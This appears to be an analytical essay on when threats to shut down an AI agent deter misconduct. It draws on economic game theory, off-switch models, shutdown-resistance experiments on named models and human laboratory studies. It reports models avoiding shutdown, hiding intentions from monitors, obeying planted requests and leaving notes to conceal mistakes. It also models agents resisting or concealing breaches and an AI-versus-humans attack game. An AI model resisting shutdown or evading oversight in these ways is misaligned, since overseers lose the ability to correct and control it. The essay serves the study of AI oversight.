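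A duty to shut down an agent also depends on somebody enforcing it. A regulator may be as reluctant to fine a company for keeping its agent as the company is to shut it down, particularly if thousands of customers use the same agent. And a legislature can repeal the duty once many people depend on such agents.

Governments can force a company to withdraw an AI without any such law. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone until the end of the month. Perez notes that the order was an export-control measure. The government justified it by citing a way to bypass the models' safeguards, and did not publish the order or its legal basis. Such an order is a poor deterrent, because a threat of shutdown can influence an AI's conduct only if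 the AI can predict which conduct will lead to shutdown.

### Choosing not to know

Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, showed that a principal who can more easily find out how an agent has performed may find it harder to commit to threats, which weakens the agent's incentives. Better information makes the principal's commitment not to renegotiate less believable.

In the shutdown game, learning more about the agents can weaken the company's threat. Suppose keeping a proven offender is worth −6 on average, but half the offenders are so useful that keeping them is worth −1, while keeping the rest is worth −11. Shutting down is worth −2. A company that can't tell them apart shuts down every offender, since −2 is better than −6, and the threat works. If a cheap audit reveals how useful each agent is, the company will keep the useful offenders, since −1 is better than −2. Useful agents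 that know how useful they are will then defect. Each time the company keeps such an agent, it is 1 better off than if it had shut the agent down, but it has suffered a breach that would not have happened without the audit.

This is compatible with the finding that fewer innocent failures, and so clearer evidence, strengthen the threat. That finding concerns evidence about what the agent did, which makes punishment more accurate, whereas evidence about what the agent is worth gives the company reasons to forgive. A single investigation after a breach will often produce both. In a separate paper on contracts, Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) make the general point that being able to observe more can't hurt parties who can rule out renegotiation, but it can hurt those who can't.

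Ignorance limits only what the company knows, and the company can end it by looking at the data. To stay ignorant, it would have to avoid collecting the data or leave them with someone who won't hand them over. This is dangerous when the AI's faults may be serious, because the records that would tempt the company to forgive a breach may also show how it happened. It is safer to give whoever decides on shutdown the evidence of the breach but not the figures on how much money the agent saves.

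### The price of never making an exception

If the company sees every breach and only untrustworthy agents commit them, it loses nothing by making a commitment that works, because it never has to act on it. In the earlier example, however, 5% of months end badly by accident, and untrustworthy agents do better by complying if they expect a shutdown after every bad month. If the company binds itself to that rule, they all comply, but it still has to shut agents down after accidental bad months.

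Under the rule, every bad month is an accident, so the company shuts down 5% of its agents even though none of them breached. At a trust of 0.6, an agent is worth 3.6 in use and −2 when shut down, so each shutdown loses 5.6. This is an average loss of 0.05 × 5.6 = 0.28 per agent. The rule prevents the 9.3 breaches per 100 agents that occur when the company decides case by case, so it is worthwhile only if a breach does more than 3 of harm.

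| Company | Cost of the rule, per agent | Breaches prevented, per 100 agents | Harm per breach above which the rule pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust 0.6, exit value −2 | 0.28 | 9.3 | 3 |
| Trust 0.8, exit value −2 | 0.44 | 14.7 | 3 |
| Trust 0.9, exit value −2 | 0.52 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Trust 0.95, exit value −2 | 0.56 | 5 | 11.2 |
| Trust 0.6, exit value −8 | 0.58 | 40 | 1.45 |

A very trusting company gains little from the rule, which stops many good agents to deter a few bad ones. The dependent company in the last row gains the most relative to what it loses. Shutdowns hurt it more, but without the rule it would never shut anything down, and all its untrustworthy agents would defect.

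The company loses less under a milder rule. It needs to shut the agent down after only slightly more than 53% of bad months to make compliance the agent's better choice. If it picks those months at random, its loss falls to about 0.15, and the rule is worthwhile once a breach does more than 1.6 of harm. Companies rarely use lotteries to decide how to treat their suppliers, and one that held the draw in private could always claim that the result had spared the agent. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that outsiders can check such a draw if it uses a public source of randomness.

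Under either rule, the company has to shut down agents it has no reason to suspect, and it would be 5.6 better off each time if it made an exception. A penalty of just over 2 was enough to make the soft company act against a proven offender. But the penalty for an exception has to be above 5.6 to hold a company to the noisy rule at this level of trust, and higher if the company trusts its agent more.

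### When a good agent fears dismissal

All these calculations assume that trustworthy agents behave the same way whether or not the company is strict. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. In its model, an honest expert's wish to look good in the short run destroys all the value of his services.

*Lecture 10* (Wolitzky 2024), from the same MIT class, works through the argument with a car mechanic as the expert. Each car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Each motorist comes once and can see which repairs earlier customers got, but not which ones they needed. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist and the wrong one −2, a good mechanic shares these payoffs, and one mechanic in ten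 is bad.

1. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines, so every replacement in a row doubles the odds that he is bad. After five in a row those odds are about 3.6 to 1. Motorists stay away once they pass 2 to 1.
2. After four in a row, a good mechanic sees a car that really needs an engine. If he replaces it, he loses all his future customers. If he does a useless tune-up, he proves that he isn't the bad type. He will do the tune-up if he values the next period at more than three quarters of the present one, assuming that motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved himself.
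3. The motorist who arrives after four replacements can foresee this. Even a good mechanic is no use to her, so she stays away.
4. Four replacements are now enough to ruin him, so he faces the same temptation after three, and so on back to the first customer.

In the end nobody hires the mechanic, even if bad mechanics are very rare. The payments agent could run into the same problem. An honest agent must sometimes pay an account that isn't on the list, and a thieving one does it constantly. If the company counts these payments and shuts the agent down at the fifth, an honest agent with four on its record will leave a genuine supplier unpaid. A reputation for firmness makes this worse, because the agent is then more certain that a fifth payment will get it shut down.

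Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, worked out when this happens. Customers must be free to stay away, and everything the expert could do that makes him worth hiring must carry some risk of looking bad. Letting motorists find out afterwards whether the repair worked removes the problem only if that information is perfectly accurate. The problem also goes away if enough mechanics do the right repair whatever the consequences for themselves.

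The collapse also depends on customers who come only once. No motorist will risk a bad repair to learn about a mechanic for the next motorist's benefit. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses are avoidable when everyone has long-run aims. A company that will use its agent for years is better placed than the motorists because it benefits from what it learns. A developer whose agent does single jobs for thousands of strangers is in much the same position as the mechanic.

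*Our distrust is very expensive* (Deb, Mitchell and Pai, 2019) studies a related problem for long-lived overseers who hire experts, such as a drug company that hires a scientist. A good scientist occasionally has promising ideas, and a bad one never does. Both want to keep the job, and only a successful trial proves that a scientist is good, so even a good scientist proposes trials of compounds that will probably fail. If the company would lose money on a good scientist who tested every weak idea, it never hires anyone, however small the chance that the scientist is bad. Bonuses for success don't solve this. The result assumes that the two sides cooperate fully once the scientist has proved to be good, and better outcomes are possible without that assumption.

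*Constraining to Motivate* (2021) finds a similar distortion in how much effort an agent puts into learning which policy is right, even though he shares the principal's aims. For some levels of required effort, he would find out if his job were safe, but doesn't when the principal may replace him. She can't fix this by announcing a better rule for whom she will keep, because she will drop the rule when she has to decide. She can, however, limit in advance which policies he may choose.

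Deb and colleagues recommend that the overseer commit to a longer trial, so that a good expert doesn't have to prove himself at once. For the company, this would mean promising not to shut the agent down for, say, six months. A dishonest agent would have six months to steal. The company could limit the promise to poor results and keep the right to shut the agent down for a breach, but only if it can use its logs to distinguish a breach from poor results.

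## What if the AI resists, hides its conduct or does not mind being shut down?

A company's threat to shut its agent down for a breach assumes that the company can stop the agent and that the agent behaves as if it loses by being shut down. Either assumption may be false.

### When the order to stop can fail

Suppose that an agent caught in a breach can resist. Resisting costs it *r*, and with probability ρ it succeeds and the agent stays in use. Breaking the rule and then resisting is worth *g* + ρ*v* − *r*, while complying is worth *v*, so the agent complies if

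(1 − ρ)v + r ≥ g

If ρ*v* is less than *r*, resisting isn't worth the trouble, and the agent complies if *v* is at least *g*, as before.

The company also has to decide whether to attempt a shutdown that the agent might successfully resist. In this table, resisting lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5, and a failed shutdown lowers the company's payoff by an extra 2.

| Chance that resistance succeeds, ρ | What the agent gets from a breach if the company tries to stop it | What it gets by complying | What the company gains by trying, compared with leaving the agent alone |
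|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 5 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 5 | −1.4 |

Once ρ is above two thirds, the company would rather leave an agent proven to have broken the rule running than try to stop it. The agent therefore breaks the rule and never has to resist, because the company does nothing. The threat is no more credible than it was when the company lost 8 by stopping the agent.

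The company can't discourage resistance with a heavier penalty, because an agent facing shutdown has nothing more to lose. It could instead promise that an agent which surrenders after a breach will stay in use on restricted duties, worth *w* to the agent. To prevent resistance, *w* must be at least ρ*v* − *r*. For the original threat to keep deterring breaches, *w* must be at most *v* − *g*. When ρ is 0.5, any *w* from 2 to 3 meets both conditions. But if resistance already makes a breach worthwhile, no *w* does, so the promise can't make a failed threat effective. It helps only after breaches committed by mistake. The agent also has to believe the promise, and the company may prefer to shut it down as soon as it surrenders.

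### Why a believed threat encourages hiding

The same condition covers concealment, if ρ is the chance that a breach stays hidden and *r* is the effort of hiding it. Whether the agent plans to resist or to hide a breach, it usually has to prepare before it knows how the company will react. If *h* is again the agent's estimate of the chance that the company will carry out its threat, the expected net gain from preparing is *h*ρ*v* − *r*, because preparing helps only if the company would otherwise have shut the agent down.

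When ρ and *r* are both 0.5, an agent that breaks the rule gains by preparing if *h* is above 0.2. It complies only if *h* is at least 0.6, compared with 0.4 when it could neither hide nor resist. When ρ is 0.8, it never complies. It breaks the rule openly if it puts the chance of shutdown at one in ten, and prepares first if it is certain of shutdown. In this case, making the threat more believable doesn't prevent breaches, but makes them harder to discover or stop.

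*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies criminology to AI incidents, including the idea of restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend rather than whether they do. It cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised a model during training for showing bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide the intentions and went on misbehaving. Anthropic also reported that exposing reasoning to grading pressure had made one line of its models substantially harder to monitor. Training had changed these models, so neither case shows an AI foreseeing a punishment and hiding from it. Both show that penalising the signs an overseer can see may remove those signs while the conduct continues.

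### Accepting shutdown as advice

An AI might also leave its off switch alone because it wants what its overseer wants and thinks she may know better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models this case. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure that a planned action is good for her. She knows what the action is worth to her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide.

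Suppose the action is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −6 otherwise, and switching the robot off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 3.6 on average. If the robot waits, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore waits, although nobody has threatened it. If she switches it off, it learns that the action would have been a mistake.

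The result depends on how reliable the human is and how unsure the robot is. If she errs with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 8.4*e*, which is better than acting as long as *e* is below about 29%. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good will wait only if she errs less than about 3% of the time. A robot that is certain the action is good won't wait if there is any chance she will err. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the human's rationality as another fact hidden from the robot. Benavoli and colleagues object that this version models an irrational person as someone who deliberately picks the worse option.

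In their own signalling version, where the human's errors come from noise in her judgment, they add a penalty for communication. If asking her carries any penalty, a robot that is certain of her wishes will bypass the switch even when she never makes mistakes. They also simulated 1,000 robots, each learning a person's tastes from 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept only a single best guess never deferred to her, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

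*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists other ways for deference to fail. A robot that can get the same information elsewhere may disable the switch, get the information, and only then decide. Ryan Carey has shown that a robot with mistaken assumptions about human values or rationality can refuse correction even though its designers built it on these principles. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites an alternative by Nayebi that ranks an AI's objectives in strict order of priority. This provably makes the AI accept correction and does not require it to be unsure of anyone's preferences.

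Deference gives a trustworthy agent a reason to accept shutdown, but it does not restrain an untrustworthy agent, which has no use for information about what the company wants.

### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

The human in the off-switch game knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption but keep the shared goal. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is of the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values for both of them:

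| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for the overseer's decision, she learns nothing about the code. Running it is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she switches the AI off, and 2 on version 2.0, so she lets it go ahead. The average result is 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, she can infer from its waiting that the code is new. She then stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, and the average rises to 1.75. An AI that wants exactly what she wants therefore acts without asking her half the time.

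Giving the human more information can make the AI act without asking more often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits if she can see only the first digit of the version number, but if she can see the whole number, the best plan has it run one kind of code without asking. A limited channel for messages can have the same effect, and in some games, adding one possible message takes the AI from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. The AI can always defer if it can tell her everything it has seen, or if she already knows it.

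So an agent that bypasses its off switch isn't necessarily untrustworthy. As with the mistaken payment rule, the company has to ask whether a trustworthy or an untrustworthy agent was more likely to do this. The agent has no such excuse if it can report fully and get an answer in time.

### Agents with nothing to lose

An agent that doesn't care whether it stays in use has a *v* of zero. It has no reason to resist shutdown, but the threat of shutdown doesn't deter it either, so it will commit any breach from which it gains something.

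The threat of shutdown deters an agent without giving it a reason to resist only if its *v* is at least *g* but no more than *r*/ρ. If the agent loses 2 by resisting and succeeds half the time, any *v* from 2 to 4 meets both conditions. If it loses only 0.5, no *v* does, because deterring a breach requires at least 2 and ruling out resistance requires no more than 1. Developers can widen the range by making the AI lose more when it resists or by making resistance less likely to succeed. If they make the AI indifferent to shutdown, the threat no longer deters it, and they must rely on its other aims or on controls that prevent the breach.

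Some researchers are trying to build agents that are indifferent to shutdown. Their reason is a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to achieve by running on, and will try to cause shutdown if it prefers what follows. Thornley instead proposes agents with no preference between outcomes of different lengths. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained such agents in small grid games where they collect coins and can press a button to make the game longer. The agents learned to choose between short and long games almost at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either.

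Thorstad objects that this wastes a lot of value. An agent that picks the shorter game half the time misses the extra coins in the longer one, and there is no limit to how much it can lose. He also thinks Thornley's theorem leaves out what happens when a person asks the AI to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could be harmful, and an AI that respects human wishes will care that somebody asked. His example is a dog that wants to eat something it has found in the street but drops it when told to. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning, which works only for an AI that already cares about the person asking.

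### Agents that want to stop

If staying in use is worth −3 to an agent, the usual threat of shutdown rewards misconduct. The agent gets −3 if it complies, because the company keeps it in use, and 2 if it breaks the rule, because the company shuts it down.

The company could reverse the arrangement by promising to shut the agent down after good work and to keep it running after a breach. The agent would then get 0 by complying and −1 by breaking the rule. But no exit value would make the company willing to keep both halves of this promise. It would prefer to shut down a well-behaved agent only if its exit value were above 3.6, and to keep a proven offender running only if that value were below −6. The company therefore needs a commitment device, or a way to leave an offender running without access to any accounts.

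*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses an idea that others have also proposed, which is to give an AI the primary goal of being shut down. The developer either adds a secondary goal for when the AI can't achieve the first, or promises to shut it down if it does a reasonable job. The AI works inside two nested enclosures, with a shutdown button just outside the inner one. The inner enclosure is deliberately weak, so that any ability dangerous to the outside world would also be enough to escape it. An AI that became more capable than its developers expected would then shut itself down before doing anything else.

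Conitzer sees many ways for this to go wrong. The AI might do damage on its way to shutdown, or delay shutdown while arranging the world to make it more certain. If it pressed the button, its developers might restart it behind a stronger inner wall, which would make the first precaution pointless. People might also depend on such an AI for years before it discovered how to switch itself off. The company with an exit value of −8 could avoid that loss by doing nothing, but here the AI makes the decision.

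### Trading with an AI instead of threatening it

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that threats between humans and more capable AI systems would lead to conflict. They have in mind systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The payoffs have the form of a prisoner's dilemma:

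| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. New penalties for bad behaviour wouldn't help, because a misaligned AI already expects to be shut down. Under present law it is property, and its owner has every reason to replace it. The company's threat failed for the same reason when a replacement was too attractive, since the AI had no assurance that behaving well would prevent shutdown.

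Humans could give AI systems a right not to be shut down. In Salib and Goldstein's model, this shifts some value from humans to an AI that obeys. The shift must be above 1,000, or the AI would do better to attack. It must also be below 2,000, or humans would do better to leave the AI alone, and it would then attack. If a one-sided attack gains 3,999 instead of 5,000, no shift meets both conditions. Humans could also take the right back later, and an AI would expect them to, because the right takes value from them.

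They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to sue. But many small trades, such as computing power in return for medical research, leave both sides better off, and an attack would end them. In the table, if future trade were worth more than 2,000 to each side, peace would be each side's best response to peace from the other.

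But attack would still be the best response to attack, so each side must also expect the other to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein think law can help by giving both sides the same expectation. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein gives reasons to doubt that this expectation would last. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. They also grow, sometimes suddenly, which makes promises about later terms hard to believe, as in Mohseni's model. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade makes both sides better off, and that humans may have something to sell for longer than people expect, even to an AI that is better at everything.

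Property also gives an AI the means to resist. Suppose that rights double the value of staying in use to 10, but that what the AI can now buy raises its chance of resisting successfully from 0.5 to 0.9. If resisting still lowers the AI's payoff by 0.5, the left side of the compliance condition falls from 3 to 1.5, and the threat no longer deters an AI that would gain 2 from a breach. Rights strengthen a threat of shutdown only if the increase in what the AI can lose outweighs the increase in its ability to resist.

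Today's systems fall outside the model, since Salib and Goldstein class them as too weak to compete with humans and easy to switch off.

### What models do when told to stop

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested whether models let a shutdown go ahead. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that this instruction took priority over every other. According to Perez, most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which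 holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much from these results about dangerous situations. They come from one harmless task, and the models had orders to complete it. When the instruction was clear, most of the remaining resistance came from a single model. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply with the shutdown, or giving a reason for it, eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

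A larger test supports part of this reading. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of agents at work and had seven models continue from there. It used 150 programming tasks and recorded sessions, with six kinds of request and ten insertion points in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests across the models. The models could check a digital signature to verify that a request came from their real operator. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' sessions.

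The signature check made a large difference. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set of tasks with the highest overall rate. The last column shows how often a model with no way to check obeyed a fake request that the researchers had planted in its data.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a planted request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
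| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

A model that ignores an unsigned order to stop may be refusing to let a stranger interrupt its work. But doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure, since 61% of those in the developers' sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these may have been confusion, because in about a fifth of all failures in those sessions the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In about a quarter, it said that the task came first. On one set of programming tasks, the failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of the record to 1.2% near the end, where more models said they had nearly finished.

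These tests depend on the model's cooperation, but a company can cut off an agent's access without it. Perez makes the related point that a model's output can't block anything unless the surrounding software executes it. The failure rates therefore aren't estimates of ρ, though they suggest that a company shouldn't rely on asking the model to cooperate.

### Do threats change what models do?

None of those tests threatened to shut a model down *for* misbehaving, and there is less evidence on how models respond to threats and penalties. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) measured how often models cheated under different kinds of pressure. Among the three models that cheated, repeated failure and criticism raised the rate from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown left it at 67%. The researchers didn't plan this comparison, and they used the threat as a source of stress rather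 than as a penalty for cheating. Still, the threat's lack of effect is a poor sign for deterrence. A cue that someone was on guard reduced cheating in GPT-5.6 from 97% to 75%, but had no effect on the other two models.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) used actual penalties, though not shutdown, in a simulated society of AI agents. Half of the sanctioned agents' next crimes came within an hour of game time after the sanction. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Its instructions were to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. The same sanctions might have deterred an agent with different instructions.

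Lemieux and Abouzeid looked for deterrence in 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026, including break-ins by agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic. They conclude that classical deterrence "has no referent in the record". The developers, their partners and the victims bore the consequences, and the agents bore none. But the record contains only cases where an agent misbehaved and somebody disclosed it. An agent that held back because it expected to be shut down would not have caused an incident, so the record can't show how often threats work.

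The evidence does suggest why an AI might not mind being shut down. The UK's AI Security Institute concluded that an agent that had deceived a software maintainer did so to complete its assigned task. If an agent cares only about its present task, it loses nothing by being shut down once the task is over, so *v* is zero by the time most companies would act. The agents in Anthropic's four incidents each worked for between 10 and 34 hours. At OpenAI, models in training left instructions for their later selves to conceal mistakes, and a monitor caught this six weeks later.

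## Do people carry out threats of this kind?

People will decide whether to shut down an AI, and they don't always play games as theory predicts. Since the 1980s, economists have paid volunteers to play games much like the firm's. Some experiments test whether the fear of being dropped keeps a tempted player honest. Others test whether players will punish at a loss to build a reputation with later players.

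### The fear of losing the next loan

In the lending game that Camerer and Weigelt described in 1988, one borrower meets eight lenders in turn, and each lender knows how the borrower treated the earlier ones. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, give these payoffs:

| Outcome | Lender | Normal borrower | Honest borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loan repaid | 40 | 60 | 60 |
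| Default | −100 | 150 | 0 |

The borrower is in the agent's position, and refusing a loan corresponds to exit. A lender gets 10 by refusing and loses 100 if the borrower defaults, so the threat to cut off a known defaulter is credible. The experiment tests whether normal borrowers heed that threat.

With these payoffs, a lender should lend if the chance of repayment is above 11/14, or about 0.79. By the same arithmetic as for an overseer with a series of agents, a borrower with *n* lenders still to come needs a reputation for honesty of at least (11/14)^*n*. If a third of borrowers are honest, normal ones should repay the first three loans and sometimes default from the fourth on. From the fifth loan on, lenders should turn away about 36% of the borrowers who have always repaid.

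Camerer and Weigelt held eight sessions and repeated the eight-loan game many times in each. A third of the borrowers were honest in three sessions, a tenth were in another three, and none were in the other two. Early on, play was far from equilibrium. With practice, lenders learned to lend freely at the start of each game and rarely at the end, and normal borrowers learned to repay until the last two loans and then usually default. Schmidt (1994) notes in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models* that the default rate rose almost steadily from loan to loan, as the theory predicts.

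But borrowers defaulted less often and started later than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt explained this by proposing that lenders came to the laboratory already believing that some people are honest whatever the payoffs. They called this belief a "homemade prior" and estimated that lenders expected 17% of normal borrowers to be honest. In the sessions where a third of borrowers really were honest, this would raise a lender's initial trust from 0.33 to about 0.45, which moves the predicted first default from the fourth loan to the fifth. The estimate was again about 17% in the sessions with no honest borrowers.

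That agreement is less impressive than it looks because, as Schmidt points out, each estimate rests on a single round of the game, the one in which defaults began. When he fitted several versions of the theory to all the rounds, he needed different corrections for different designs. When Camerer and colleagues fitted a version of equilibrium that allows for mistakes, they got the best fit by assuming that lenders believed 91% of normal borrowers were honest, an assumption they call absurd. That version misclassified borrowers who were protecting their reputations as people who simply liked to repay, so it missed the jump in defaults at the end.

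They prefer a model in which lenders learn only from experience, while most borrowers understand this and teach the lenders to keep lending. It correctly predicted about 76% of choices in data not used to fit it, compared with 72% for the equilibrium version. People can therefore reach roughly the equilibrium without doing the mathematics, but they need many rounds of practice, which a firm overseeing one important agent doesn't get.

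Some lenders also lent to borrowers who had already defaulted. In the standard theory this is always a mistake, because only a normal borrower would default. In Schmidt's model it can be sensible, because everyone believes that any move may be a slip, like a cheque lost in the post. A borrower with a good record can therefore survive a default that would ruin one with a poor record. The firm that excuses a trusted agent's bad month reasons the same way.

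The theory did worst when the payoffs changed. Schmidt describes a replication with six loans, followed by a version in which normal borrowers gained less by defaulting. In equilibrium, borrowers should then behave as before and lenders should lend less often, but neither prediction held. The same reasoning led to the odd result that a distrusted agent defects just as often when shutdown becomes worse for it, so the lending experiments don't give that result good support. They do give good support to the simpler claim that a credible threat of exit keeps a tempted player honest until near the end.

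### Punishing at a loss

An overseer who depends on her agent loses something by shutting it down, whereas lenders lost nothing by refusing a defaulter, so the chain-store game is a better test of her position. In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had one monopolist face eight possible entrants in turn. "Weak" monopolists, who earn more by giving in to any single entrant, often fought the early ones, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no strong monopolists for them to imitate. But several detailed predictions of reputation theory failed.

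Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, ran the game again at Princeton with the same payoffs. A weak defender gets 300 points if the entrant stays out, 160 if he gives in and 70 if he fights. Fighting therefore earns him 90 points less than giving in, but he gains 140 for each later entrant that the fight scares off. One defender in three was "committed", with payoffs that made fighting the better choice even with no later entrants to deter. Some sessions had eight entrants and others had four.

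With eight entrants, weak defenders should always fight the first three, and since those entrants can foresee this, none of them should enter. Each later entrant should enter about 36% of the time if the defender has never given in. The volunteers behaved quite differently:

| | Prediction with eight entrants | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First entrant | Stays out | Usually entered |
| Weak defender's response to the first entrant | Always fights | Usually gave in |
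| Middle of the series | Fighting becomes less common | Fighting became more common |
| Next-to-last entrant | Weak defenders often give in | Most weak defenders who had not yet given in still fought |

Jung and colleagues had found the same excess near the end. Half of the inexperienced weak monopolists who had not yet given in to an entrant fought the next-to-last one.

Weak defenders fought mostly to build a reputation. When Tingley and Walter had other volunteers play the game only once, with no later entrants to deter, weak defenders chose to fight just 8% of the time. A reputation for fighting did help, since entrants were significantly more likely to challenge a defender they had seen give in.

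The length of the series, however, made little difference, although in theory a defender facing eight entrants has much more reason to fight early than one facing four. Defenders in the longer game were in fact 24 percentage points less likely to fight the first entrant. Some volunteers gave in every time they were weak, and one advised future players to "Pick whatever option gives you 160 every time". Others fought for too long, perhaps because players lose so little from a late mistake that they hardly notice it. In the fourth run of the longer game, weak defenders still gave in to the first entrant about half the time.

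One weakness in the design is that defenders chose their response before they knew whether anyone had entered, and it is easier to be tough on a hypothetical entrant than a real one. Tingley and Walter checked this in a single-round version, and volunteers who decided after the entry behaved almost identically to those who decided beforehand. But the stakes were small, since volunteers earned a total of $18 to $30 for about an hour's play.

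In theory, an overseer who will face many agents can deter even the first without having shut any down, because the agents can work out what she would do. Hardly any first entrants in these experiments reasoned that way, and defenders began to deter entrants only after they had fought. A company that has never shut down an AI should therefore not assume that it has a reputation for firmness.

Overseers who play this badly may still deter an agent that predicts them well. Suppose that a third of overseers are firm, as in the experiment, and that half of the soft ones shut down the first offender. The chance of shutdown is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or about 67%. The agent in the running example does better to comply once that chance reaches 40%. Nobody knows the real share of firm overseers, but it is probably lower where companies depend heavily on their agents.

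### When someone else is waiting for the job

Ending a relationship is a common punishment in laboratory labour markets. In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) had volunteers trade as firms and workers with nobody to enforce their contracts. Lasting partnerships formed anyway. Firms punished low effort by ending the relationship, which strongly affected how well workers kept their side of the bargain.

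This market had more workers than jobs, so a firm that dropped a worker could hire another, and the worker risked unemployment. In the shutdown game's terms, the exit value and the value of being kept were both high. A follow-up experiment, *Competition & Relational Contracts*, removed the threat of unemployment. Lasting agreements still emerged, because firms paid workers who performed well more than the average market wage, and a worker who was dropped would lose the difference.

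A firm with a scarce AI could try the same thing by giving a well-behaved agent something that it would lose in a shutdown. The firm would have to know what the agent values, whereas the employers in the experiment knew that everyone was playing for money. A reward also doesn't help a firm that can't do without its agent, because an agent that can predict the firm's decision will expect to keep the reward after a breach.

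### Why boards rarely fire chief executives

Outside the laboratory, company boards have a threat much like the overseer's. They hire a chief executive without knowing how good she is, learn from her results, and can dismiss her, though doing so has drawbacks. Boards seldom use this power, and those at Fortune 500 companies fire about 2% of their chief executives each year, according to the finance professor Lucian Taylor, quoted in The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011).

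To judge whether a 2% dismissal rate is low, Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, built a model in which boards gradually learn a chief executive's ability and pay a cost to replace her. To produce so few dismissals, the cost had to be at least $200 million to shareholders for the average board. Boards behave as if they face this cost, but they need not actually pay it. Taylor concludes that only a small part of it is a real loss to shareholders, such as severance pay.

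Taylor calls the rest entrenchment. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, describes this as a cost that directors feel but shareholders don't, for instance when a director is friends with the chief executive. He estimates that shareholder value would be 3% higher without entrenchment, if nothing else changed.

The exit value therefore depends on who makes the decision. Suppose the manager who would have to shut down the firm's agent chose it himself and has defended it in meetings. Shutting it down is worth −2 to the firm, but he would also lose 5 by admitting his mistake, so his exit value is −7. He would rather keep a proven offender at −6, even though the firm would gain 4 by stopping it. An agent that predicts decisions well will base its prediction on the manager's payoffs rather than the firm's. A firm can easily avoid this problem by having someone other than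 the agent's sponsor decide what to do after a breach.

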